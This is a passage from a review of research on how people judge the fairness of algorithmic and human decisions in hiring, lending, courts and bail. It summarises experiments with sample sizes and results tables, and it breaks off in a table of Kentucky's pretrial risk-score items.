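Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people rate an algorithm as less fair, even when they expect it to be less biased, because they think it works from incomplete information. It does better on one of Leventhal's rules, bias suppression, but worse on another, accuracy. People expect it to turn qualities such as leadership into figures or leave them out (quantification), and they think that without this information it can't judge the rest in context (decontextualisation). An applicant who took two years off to look after a sick parent may want someone to consider the reason for the gap, and being told that the software treats every gap alike would not help.

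Newman and colleagues describe how personnel analysts at Google proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. The analysts could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the company's engineers rejected the proposal. The head of the department concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions". The engineers may have objected only because they wanted to keep the decisions for themselves, so Newman and colleagues tested people who had no such power.

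In their first experiment, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen the employees. On a seven-point scale of fairness, participants rated the algorithm 4.21 on average and the managers 4.92. They thought both took about equal account of measurable things such as hours worked and client billing, but that the algorithm took less account of leadership skills, attitude to clients and potential (4.53 against 5.43). This partly explained why the algorithm seemed less fair. Participants guessed that the algorithm considered about seven factors and the managers about six, so it did not seem less fair because it considered too few.

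Participants judged layoffs less fair than promotions, but the algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between them. This is weak evidence against the claim. With about 50 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed an interaction as large as the ones Choi and Chao found. Participants also judged what an unnamed company did to other people, whereas Choi and Chao's participants imagined the loss as their own.

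The second experiment took place at a large private university whose staff knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. Either an algorithm or a team would run the process, and it would use either numbers, such as hours worked and projects completed, or qualities, such as leadership and potential for growth.

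| Fairness, from 1 to 7 | Average |
|---|---|
| Personnel algorithm | 3.35 |
| Personnel team | 3.52 |
| Numerical factors | 3.30 |
| Personal qualities | 3.58 |

Both differences are small, and the kind of information mattered slightly more than who used it. Neither effect changed the size of the other. Employees thought better of an algorithm that used information about leadership and potential, but they still preferred a team that used the same information. So an employer can't entirely remove the suspicion by saying its software evaluates the whole person. Because the same process covered both raises and layoffs, the experiment doesn't show whether employees would have minded the algorithm more or less when the news was bad.

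### What job seekers would choose

In these experiments, people judged a procedure without knowing how often it went wrong, so they may have wanted a human only because they expected the algorithm to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues separated the preference for a human from expectations about accuracy with a conjoint experiment, in which participants see two options described feature by feature and pick one. Researchers vary all the features randomly and independently, so they can work out how much each contributes to the choice.

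The 1,919 participants, all job seekers in the United States, each chose eight times between two hiring systems that might evaluate them. The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether there was an independent audit for bias. They also differed in whether applicants could get an explanation, ask for a human evaluation from the outset (an opt-out), or have a human review a rejection (an appeal). In one pair, for example, the AI decided alone in the first system, which wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In the second, a human decided after the AI's suggestion, and the system explained its decisions but wrongly rejected 30%.

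A feature's effect is the share of times people chose systems with it minus the share of times they chose systems without it, averaged over all the other features.

| Change to the system | Rise in the share choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
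| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Having a human decide mattered to job seekers about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The bias audit, the feature most directly related to impartiality, mattered least. New York City requires such audits of some hiring tools, while the European Union requires human oversight. Job seekers may not have valued the audit much because they already thought software was unbiased, or because an audit of the whole system does not help an individual applicant with a complaint.

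Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. Suppose they do, and that an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, it would help five if the system wrongly rejected 10% and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%, so people should value it three times as much in the worse system. Since the appeal added 15.6 points on average, its effect should have risen from about 8 points to about 23, but it hardly changed. Using an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The opt-out gave the same result. For the audit, they could rule out a change of more than 5 points, the limit they had set in advance.

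The advantage of having a human involved was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, so it didn't grow as errors became more common. But the error rate described the whole system, so a job seeker who saw "30%" next to a human decision-maker might have concluded that the human wasn't helping.

People may value an appeal partly for the respect it shows them, as Lind and Tyler would expect. This recalls the students who thought a procedure fairer when they could comment on a workload that the experimenter had already fixed. Wang and colleagues mention other possibilities. Job seekers may doubt that an appeal works in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the offer of one as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated. Or many people may simply have counted the advantages in each column. Someone who chooses the system with more rows marked "available"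 will value an appeal equally at every error rate, even if they don't care about the respect it shows.

No one in this experiment was rejected, so it measures what people want before a decision is made. Its results still make it seem unlikely that job seekers would happily give up the chance to contest a decision in return for an impartial machine. But they may tolerate a system they disapprove of. On five-point scales, participants' belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85, and their intention to apply to employers who use it averaged 3.24. About 8% thought it illegitimate but intended to apply anyway, so an employer can't assume that everyone who applies approves of the system.

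### Less anger at a biased algorithm

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon said it had never used the tool. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, built around a similar case, that tested whether people mind discrimination less when software is responsible. The paper calls this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit.

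In the basic version, participants read that AeonTech, an invented software company, hired almost no women although many applied. Either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave each application one to five stars and passed the best to a hiring committee. An audit had found that few women were hired because the specialist or algorithm systematically gave them fewer stars than men. In the first study, 230 Americans rated the specialist or algorithm on scales from 0 to 100.

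| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Objective | 51 | 25 |
| Motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |

Participants knew that the algorithm had discriminated, yet still rated it twice as objective as the human. This is a clear example of people seeing an algorithm as impartial despite evidence that it treated people unequally. However, they also gave it a score of 54 for prejudice, slightly above the middle of the scale.

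The second study added three questions about anger, outrage and disgust at the discriminatory actions. These reactions scored 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the human did, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers would call small to medium. The algorithm's lower rating for prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference. Bigman and colleagues first tested 240 people, found no significant effect, and then raised the sample to about 800. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, the result survives a correction for it, and five further experiments on gender, race and age discrimination also found less outrage at the algorithm. The differences in those experiments ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The lowest figure comes from the largest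 sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general public.

Familiarity with the technology did not remove the effect. At five Norwegian companies that supply technology to banks, 155 employees imagined that their own employer had given either a man or a computer program complete control over hiring engineers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 6.60 for the man and 6.16 for the program. The gap was widest among employees who said they knew most about AI, and absent among those who said they knew little. Perhaps people who understand how such a program learns from past data find it harder to think of it as sexist.

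The same employees also said whether the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit, try to hire more women, and replace the man or program responsible. Their answers did not differ significantly between the man and the program. A sample of 155 could be too small to detect a modest difference, but these questions measure scrutiny more closely than outrage does, since people may want an audit without being outraged.

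### Sexist programmers

Bigman and colleagues tested whether perceived prejudice causes the outrage by varying it directly. In a study of 783 Americans and Canadians, all participants read about the same discrimination by a program. Some read that the program came from a company run by men, with a reputation for being hostile to women and paying them less. Others read that it came from a company run by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers.

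| Culprit | Motivated by prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm, sexist programmers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm, egalitarian programmers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The outrage deficit vanished when the programmers were sexist. This is better evidence on the role of impartiality than Choi and Chao's warning about bias, whose effect was too uncertain to interpret. But Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants, who had just read that the programmers' company underpaid women, may have let anger at the company affect their opinion of the program. The last row is more worrying, because the programmers' good reputation made people less angry about a program that kept women out of jobs.

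In another experiment, changing perceived prejudice did not change outrage. Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm to 737 people either as a mathematical tool or as something like a human on a hiring committee, with its own tastes and opinions. The human-like description raised the prejudice rating by 13 points out of 100, about as much as the gap between human and algorithm in the second study, but outrage was 52 with either description. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive human-like machines more, which cancelled out the extra anger. It is also possible that perceived prejudice matters less than the earlier analysis implied. People have other reasons to be calmer about a biased algorithm, including the belief that it is easier to fix than a biased person.

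Nearly all of these findings concern onlookers. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, but among women the difference was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) reports four experiments and an analysis of existing data, which found that members of groups protected by discrimination law respond more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as a human would. This fits the result for the sexist programmers and suggests that a machine's apparent neutrality protects an employer less once people can see how it classifies them.

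### Who answers for the discrimination

People can be angry at an act without blaming the organisation behind it. Bigman and colleagues got mixed results when they asked about the company. In one study, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning that its screening discriminated against women.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
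| Algorithm screens applications | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
| Human screens applications | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible. But people already disliked the use of an algorithm, so the company that used one ended up no better off, and if anything slightly worse. In another study, participants compared two discriminating companies and blamed the one with the algorithm a little less (54 against 60). Seeing both may have drawn attention to the difference. When the companies hired unusually many women, the one with the algorithm also got less praise (42 against 51). Applicants in Yalcin and colleagues' studies likewise responded less positively to good news when it came from an algorithm.

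The largest effect on the company was on support for holding it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected programmers were suing AeonTech under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, and that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 67 when the human had. This difference would help employers if jurors shared it, but it isn't obviously a mistake, because the men were asked about intent, and an algorithm may have none. The study did not cover claims over practices that disadvantage a group without intent, which US law also allows. It also did not include women, who would sit on a real jury.

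A large preregistered experiment in the Netherlands found no such leniency. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people about discrimination in public services. Participants held public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had.

People held the organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside firm had. This gives public bodies a reason to outsource, which Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn could leave gaps in accountability. A rejected claimant can complain to a public office, but the supplier may be harder to reach, and the office can say that it didn't build the system.

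However, outsourcing doesn't explain why the Dutch results differ from those of Bigman and colleagues. The program in the AeonTech story was the company's own, and judging by the Dutch results, that should have made people hold the company more responsible.

### The same mistakes from a model and an analyst

In a third setting, people judged a biased algorithm more harshly than a biased human. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans the profiles of ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of whether each would repay. The predictions came from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid, and they rated the prediction.

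Every participant saw four mistakes, all of them good borrowers wrongly classed as bad risks. In the unbiased version, two of the four were men and two were women. In the biased version, all four were women, so every woman who repaid her loan had been classed as a bad risk. Because the number of mistakes was always four, accuracy was the same in both versions and for both analyst and model.

Before the first mistake, people rated the analyst and the model alike. Over the whole experiment, they rated the model about a third of a standard deviation lower for fairness, and half a standard deviation lower when asked whether their own bank should use it. After a first biased mistake, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 standard deviations further than the analyst's. After a first unbiased mistake, the difference was not significant.

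With only about 45 people in each version, that last contrast between a significant difference and a non-significant one does not establish that bias made the gap wider. By chance, the group that saw the model also had a higher share of women (57%) than the group that saw the analyst (35%). This is less of a concern because Mok and colleagues found that men and women answered the questions similarly overall. The evidence is stronger for the general finding that people think identical mistakes are less fair when a model makes them.

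Among the written comments that the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. One participant called the biased model "pretty sexist". Two participants who had watched the biased analyst misjudge every creditworthy woman praised the analyst as fair.

### Anger, responsibility and fairness

These experiments asked different questions, and the answers line up with the questions fairly well.

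| Setting | What people judged | Algorithm compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Outrage at the discriminatory actions | Less |
| Hiring | Liability for intentional discrimination | Less |
| Hiring, companies side by side | Blame, punishment and anger at the company | Slightly less |
| Hiring, one company | Outrage at the company afterwards | No significant difference |
| Hiring, one company | Fairness of the process | No significant difference |
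| Dutch public services | Responsibility of the organisation | No less |
| Loans | Fairness of the predictions | Less fair |

People are more lenient towards the algorithm mainly when the question is about motive. Anger depends heavily on why someone acted, and so does liability for intentional discrimination. But a procedure can be unfair even if nobody meant it to be, and an organisation can be responsible for a system that has no intentions. Bigman and colleagues' participants rated the hiring process as about equally unfair in both versions, with averages of 18 and 20 out of 100. Treating anger, responsibility and fairness as separate judgements may therefore resolve much of the apparent conflict.

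The side-by-side companies are an exception, and the setting probably also matters. A public body has a duty to treat citizens equally, and citizens can't go elsewhere, so citizens may be less willing to accept software as an excuse. Many Dutch participants would also have remembered a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to describe the same discrimination in a company and a public office, and ask about both anger and responsibility.

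The experiments also differed in how people learned of the bias. In the AeonTech story an audit revealed it, while participants in the loan experiment had to notice it themselves. They seem to have noticed it more readily in the model than in the analyst, which is reassuring, because people who believed firmly in a machine's impartiality might have overlooked it. But participants saw ten cases with the right answers supplied, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only their own case, without the right answer, and may never suspect that an appeal would be worthwhile.

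## Court rulings and punishments by AI judges

Punishment is a clearer test than hiring of whether people accept a harsh decision more readily from a machine, because people punished for breaking a rule usually know who decided and why, while rejected job applicants may never learn either. Locci and Massoni (2025) ran such a test with real money in *Judged by Robots*.

### Fined by a computer or by a person

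Participants played 20 rounds of a public good game, which economists use to study cooperation, in groups of five that changed every round. Four members each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each point they put in earned half a point for each of the four, which made two points in total but only half a point for the contributor. A selfish player would keep their points and let the others contribute.

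The fifth member contributed nothing and acted as the punisher. Anyone who put in fewer than 200 points had to receive a penalty and chose whether the punisher or a computer would impose it. For example, a player who contributed 100 points gained 50 by holding back, so a 95-point penalty left them 45 points worse off in that round than if they had contributed everything. At the end, Locci and Massoni drew one round at random and paid players 3.7 cents for each point they earned in it.

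There were three versions of the game:

- Fixed rule: the punisher and the computer both followed one table, under which contributing 100 points might cost 95.
- Mild or severe rule: there were two tables, one of them 55 points harsher at every level, so contributing 100 points cost either 95 or 150. The punisher chose between the tables, while the computer picked one at random.
- Unknown penalty: players knew only that they would lose some points.

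Players then rated how fair their punishment was. In all three versions, ratings of severe penalties did not differ significantly between the computer and the human. Ratings of milder penalties differed in only one version. When the human could have used the severe table but chose the mild one, players rated the penalty fairer than a mild one from the computer.

Players also rated a human's severe penalties as less fair when the human was free to choose them than under the fixed rule, but their ratings of the computer's severe penalties did not change significantly. They seem to have credited the human for mercy and blamed them for harshness, but did neither for the computer's random draw. A machine's ratings can therefore catch up with a person's as penalties get harsher without anyone thinking better of the machine. This resembles the shrinking dislike in the invented figures for the warehouse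 test. In the free-choice version, the computer's severe penalties scored slightly higher than the human's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The ratings come from people who had picked their own punisher. Players who distrusted computers could avoid the computer, which would hide a difference that exists among people in general. Having a choice, which defendants don't get, may also have made both punishers seem fairer. The stakes were also low, since the harsher table cost a player about €2 more, and only if Locci and Massoni drew that round.

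When players chose a punisher, those who had held back a lot preferred the computer if they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. In the version with two tables, accuracy can't have been the reason, because the computer effectively chose a table at random, with equal odds. These players may have feared that a person would be angry with them, or calculated that a person would pick the severe table more than half the time. Both explanations fit Tyler, Huo and Lind's finding about how people choose procedures in advance. But the computer's severe penalties did not seem any fairer to players once they had received them.

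### The human-AI fairness gap

In 1977 the human rights scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that the law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers did much of the judging, because computers, "unless programmed to be biased, will have no bias". Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) quote this passage in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and report two large experiments on how Americans see legal proceedings with computer judges.

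In the first study, 1,710 adults read one of three cases about a 25-year-old called John Smith. The decision went against him in all three. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the text described both as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the published regression.

| Case | What John lost | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
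|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $2,500 for a camera he believed was damaged | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | His freedom until his trial on a drugs charge | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 15 years, the maximum for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Chen and colleagues call the difference the human-AI fairness gap. It averaged 0.47 points across the three cases. In the second experiment, all 5,086 adults read the bail case, and the gap was 0.58 points.

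The gap grew as John lost more, and the algorithm was clearly behind at sentencing. If people took harsh rulings better from a machine, the gap should have shrunk or reversed. However, the growth was well within what chance could produce. Judging by the standard errors, the true change between refund and sentencing could be anything from 0.25 points in the algorithm's favour to 0.65 against it.

But the three cases differ in more than severity. Participants thought the 15-year sentence was fairer than the refusal of a refund with either kind of judge, presumably because John had pleaded guilty after a robbery in which a bank teller died of fright. Because John never won, the experiments also can't show whether the algorithm's disadvantage is smaller after a defeat than after a victory, the comparison behind Choi and Chao's results.

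Choi and Chao's participants who lost rated the AI as fairer than the manager, while Chen and colleagues' participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the judge. This may be partly because Choi and Chao's fairness score consisted largely of impartiality ratings, while Chen and colleagues did not measure impartiality. Chen and colleagues' participants may have thought the algorithm was less biased than a judge but still less fair overall, as Newman and colleagues found with personnel decisions. They were also judging John's loss rather than their own.

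Beliefs about quality explain a good part of the gap. Participants in the bail experiment estimated how often the decision-maker was right. They also rated how thoroughly it considered the facts, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to put his arguments. Lower perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, lower perceived thoroughness for 27%, understanding of John's perspective for 12%, and his feeling able to put his arguments for 2%. These shares rest on strong assumptions. Accuracy had the largest share even though participants had read that both decision-makers could predict John's behaviour very accurately. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could close, or even reverse, if algorithms demonstrably made fewer mistakes. People would then accept the AI judge because of its accuracy rather than its impartiality.

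### A hearing before a machine

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. When the algorithm was deciding, John spoke to a computer at the hearing. It transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. "Interpretable" meant that anyone could follow a flowchart and work out how much each factor had counted, which is different from giving John a reason for the result.

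In the bail experiment, the two features raised fairness ratings by these amounts:

| Feature | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| Interpretable decision | +0.34 | +0.26 |

The features helped the human judge slightly more, but the difference was not significant. People evidently see some point in a hearing before a machine. That is surprising if hearings matter because they show respect, since it is hard to see how a transcription program could show any. Perhaps people credit the court that provides the hearing, or expect better decisions from a judge with more information.

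An AI judge with both features scored about as well as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that it could make AI judges acceptable where human judges are too expensive to offer hearings. But the gap between human and AI judges would stay about as wide if a court gave both the same features, and would widen if it replaced a human who held hearings with an algorithm that didn't.

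### Two hours of cleaning or a year in prison

Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, kept the punishment the same and changed only who imposed it. The 209 participants read about someone who refused to pick up their dog's waste and got two hours of community service, or someone who set fire to dry grass, destroying ten hectares of old forest, and got a year in prison. Either a judge or an AI program had analysed the offence. Participants rated how fair the punishment was and how much it would deter others.

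Participants rated the AI's punishments about as fair as the judge's, with averages of 5.01 and 5.16 on a seven-point scale. They rated the AI's punishments as a stronger deterrent overall (4.46 against 4.14), possibly because nobody can talk a program into letting them off. When the cases were analysed separately, this difference was significant only for the dog owner. The AI had no clear advantage in the more serious case, where its advantage should have been larger if belief in a machine's impartiality makes people accept harsher decisions.

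This experiment is too small to settle much. About 50 people read each version, so it could have missed a fairness gap as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. Most participants were friends, relatives or fellow students of the students who recruited them, and by chance the AI group was older and included more women. Deterrence also differs from acceptance, because people may expect a punishment to deter others and still want to contest it when they receive it.

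### When AI only helps the judge

Few courts propose to let AI pass sentence, but judges already use it for paperwork. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used an AI assistant. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and made all the evaluative judgements personally. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes two experiments in which Joe Tomlinson and colleagues tested how the public would react to this kind of help.

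Each experiment used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population. Half the scenarios described how the Social Entitlement Chamber, the tribunal that hears disputes over state benefits, currently handles an appeal. The others added an AI tool that either summarised the case papers (1,186 participants) or recorded and summarised the hearing (1,242 participants). A human judge decided the appeal in every scenario.

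| AI's task | Participants agreed that | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the papers | The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summarise the papers | The judge could make an informed decision (strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summarise the hearing | The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Summarise the hearing | The judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

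The tribunal without AI scored 57.9% for fairness in one experiment and 23.3% in the other. The two figures may count different strengths of agreement, so comparing percentages within an experiment is safer than comparing them between experiments. Within each experiment, the AI tool lowered the tribunal's ratings on every dimension that Tomlinson and colleagues measured, including dignity and transparency. A summary of the papers lowered ratings more than a summary of the hearing, perhaps because people assume that a judge with a summary won't read the originals.

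In their written comments, participants often called the tools shortcuts that didn't belong in a judge's work. Some suspected that the government might use AI to manipulate the outcome. A claimant's opponent in a benefits appeal is usually a government body, so people can accept that a program has no personal dislike of a claimant and still doubt its impartiality because they distrust the state that installed it.

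These experiments measured people's opinions of a procedure, not whether they would accept losing an appeal. Sargeant found no study of people whose own case an AI tool had helped to decide, advise on or sort in a UK justice setting. Real claimants might mind an AI summary less than survey participants do if it brought their hearing forward by months, or more if they thought it had made them lose.

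The reaction also varies between countries. Sargeant describes a nationally representative experiment in Kenya in which 2,246 people read about a judge who relied on legal analysis from either a human clerk or an AI one. They saw the two decisions as about equally legitimate. Kenyans may trust their courts differently, but the comparison was also more favorable to the AI, which replaced a clerk in the Kenyan story but seemed to replace some of the judge's own attention in the British one. The 1,800 participants in a US survey thought best of judges who used no AI and worst of judges who relied on it entirely.

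In another experiment, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair than the human's, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved, but they rated the joint decision much like the human's. The sample was small for three groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between human and joint decisions. If the result holds, a court could use nominal human oversight to make an unfair algorithmic procedure look legitimate, a risk that Pascal Langenbach and colleagues point out in a seminar abstract from ACLE, a law and economics centre in Amsterdam.

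### Doubts about human judges

A machine's neutrality may matter more in a disciplinary meeting than in a courtroom, because judges are already supposed to be impartial. An HR manager works for one side of a workplace dispute, and an employee may know of grudges and friendships that affect the manager's decisions. This difference would help explain why Choi and Chao's AI did better than the manager, while the AI judges did no better than the human ones.

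If belief in a machine's impartiality makes people accept harsher decisions, they should be more open to AI judges after learning that human judges treat defendants unequally. Jonas Ludwig and colleagues tested this in an experiment, summarised by Sargeant, with 298 members of the public in Germany and 267 judges from Bavarian regional courts. Learning about unequal sentencing made the public participants more willing to accept AI in sentencing decisions. It did not have this effect on the judges, who were far more sceptical of AI to begin with and already knew about the disparities.

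This is the best evidence from the courts that support for AI depends on how biased human judges seem. However, participants said whether they would accept AI in sentencing in general, and someone who favours it in principle may feel differently about a long sentence of their own. Unequal sentences are also inconsistent, so the information may have made people want more consistent judges, whatever they thought about bias.

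In the American survey, participants who believed that judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants. The researchers suggest that some groups may see AI as a possible way to correct human bias. A correlation between two kinds of trust is weak evidence for that idea, which also fits poorly with the negative reactions of protected groups in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*.

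### Explanations and the intention to appeal

Unlike these studies, one from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked people whether they would contest the ruling. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, a second learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. All then rated their intention to appeal from 1 to 7.

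| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. Feeling respected may well also explain the drop in intended appeals, but these percentages measure only its role in trust.

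The study provides no evidence about impartiality, because every participant read about an AI-assisted court. Without a group whose judge worked alone, we cannot tell whether people would appeal a human's ruling more or less readily, or whether a human judge's explanation would have worked just as well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, interpretable decisions improved opinions of both human and AI judges. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach likewise report that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. The starting level of 5.26 may also be unusually high, since people expect a court to explain why they lost.

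More troubling, a general description of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point reduction from an account of how it reached its recommendation. The specific account could help someone judge whether they have grounds for appeal, but the general description tells them little about their own case. Average intentions stayed above the middle of the scale, so the explanations didn't persuade people to give up. They may still have discouraged some appeals that would have succeeded, but the study couldn't check this because its rulings weren't defined as right or wrong.

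Courts can now produce written reasons with little effort. Sargeant describes a field study of courts in Shenzhen, China, where judges routinely make an initial decision, have a language model draft the reasoning, and then revise the draft. The researchers, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, warn that the model may select arguments that support whatever the judge decided first. Judges who write out their own reasons sometimes discover that they can't justify a decision, and using a model could weaken this check on mistakes. If fluent reasons also make the losing party less likely to appeal, appeals would become a weaker check too.

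### Applying a rule and choosing a penalty

People may object less to a machine that applies a rule than to one that decides what the rule should be. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested this distinction in business ethics. They use "moral compliance" to mean upholding standards that someone else has set, such as a ban on forced labour among a clothing company's suppliers.

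In one of their five experiments, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to profit. Either an AI system or an executive checked that the bank kept to its ethical standards. Participants rated the bank and its checks at 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), and this difference statistically explained part of the gap in ratings. The finding is close to the popular idea that a machine has no favourites, but it concerns self-interest rather than prejudice.

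Nyilasy and colleagues tried to change these suspicions directly, but the result was inconclusive. In another experiment, they told some of the 601 participants that the AI or executive had previously put profit before ethics. If motives explained the AI's advantage, this news should have removed it. The AI's lead in how willing people were to buy the company's shoes was 0.30 points with the news and 0.32 without. But participants still suspected the executive of worse motives than the AI, so the result doesn't rule out motives as the explanation. People who believe that machines don't want money may keep believing it even after reading that an AI put profit before ethics.

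The last experiment compared the two roles. All 302 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, with 100 meaning the AI.

| Role | Average preference for the AI | Mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives | Said moral questions need a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding existing rules | 46.9 | 35% | 33% |
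| Deciding what the rules should be | 34.5 | 18% | 52% |

The AI did better as an enforcer than as a decision-maker, but even as an enforcer it only matched the human, whereas in the earlier experiments it had done better. Those scenarios emphasised that executives had a financial reason to cheat, while this one gave the incentive to the company as a whole, which may have made Everett look less suspect. People in this experiment also compared the AI and the human directly instead of reading about only one of them.

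None of this involved courts or punishments, and the participants were consumers with nothing at stake. But the same distinction applies to John Smith's case. The law in the story set a sentence of five to fifteen years for manslaughter, and checking that a sentence falls within that range is compliance. How harsh the sentence is depends on the choice within the range. Choosing fifteen years instead of five means weighing John's record, his distress and the nature of the crime, and the people who wanted a human to decide moral questions would probably want one to decide this too.

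A legislature could remove the choice of penalty by fixing it in advance. Locci and Massoni used a fixed rule of this kind, and players rated the computer's severe penalties as no fairer than the human's. The rule bound both equally, so the human had no chance to show favouritism or temper. A machine's lack of motives is an advantage only if people think a human in its place might bend the rule.

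## Bail: judges, risk scores and cover for detention

In an American bail hearing, a human judge makes the decision, often within a few minutes and with an algorithm's risk score available. This section asks whether a score makes officials more willing to impose detention, not whether it makes anyone more willing to accept being detained. Judges might rely on a score because they think it is impartial, or because they expect to be blamed less if a decision goes wrong, which they can expect without thinking the score is impartial. Most of the evidence fits fear of blame better than belief in impartiality, although none of the studies measured both.

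### What a risk score is

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions under which the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge may require only a promise to return, add supervision, or set money bail, which the defendant must post to get out. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail without having been convicted. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

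People often discuss these scores as artificial intelligence. Most are closer to a questionnaire, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on them. Kentucky has used one since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 to mid-2013, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, worked like this:

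| If the defendant... | Points |
|---|---|
| faces a new charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| has a conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| has no verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| has a warrant for missing court, or missed court before in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| has misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| has a history of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| has no verified means of support | 1 |
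| faces a class A, B or C felony charge now | 1 |
| missed court before over a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| has felony convictions | 1 |
| has convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| is on probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

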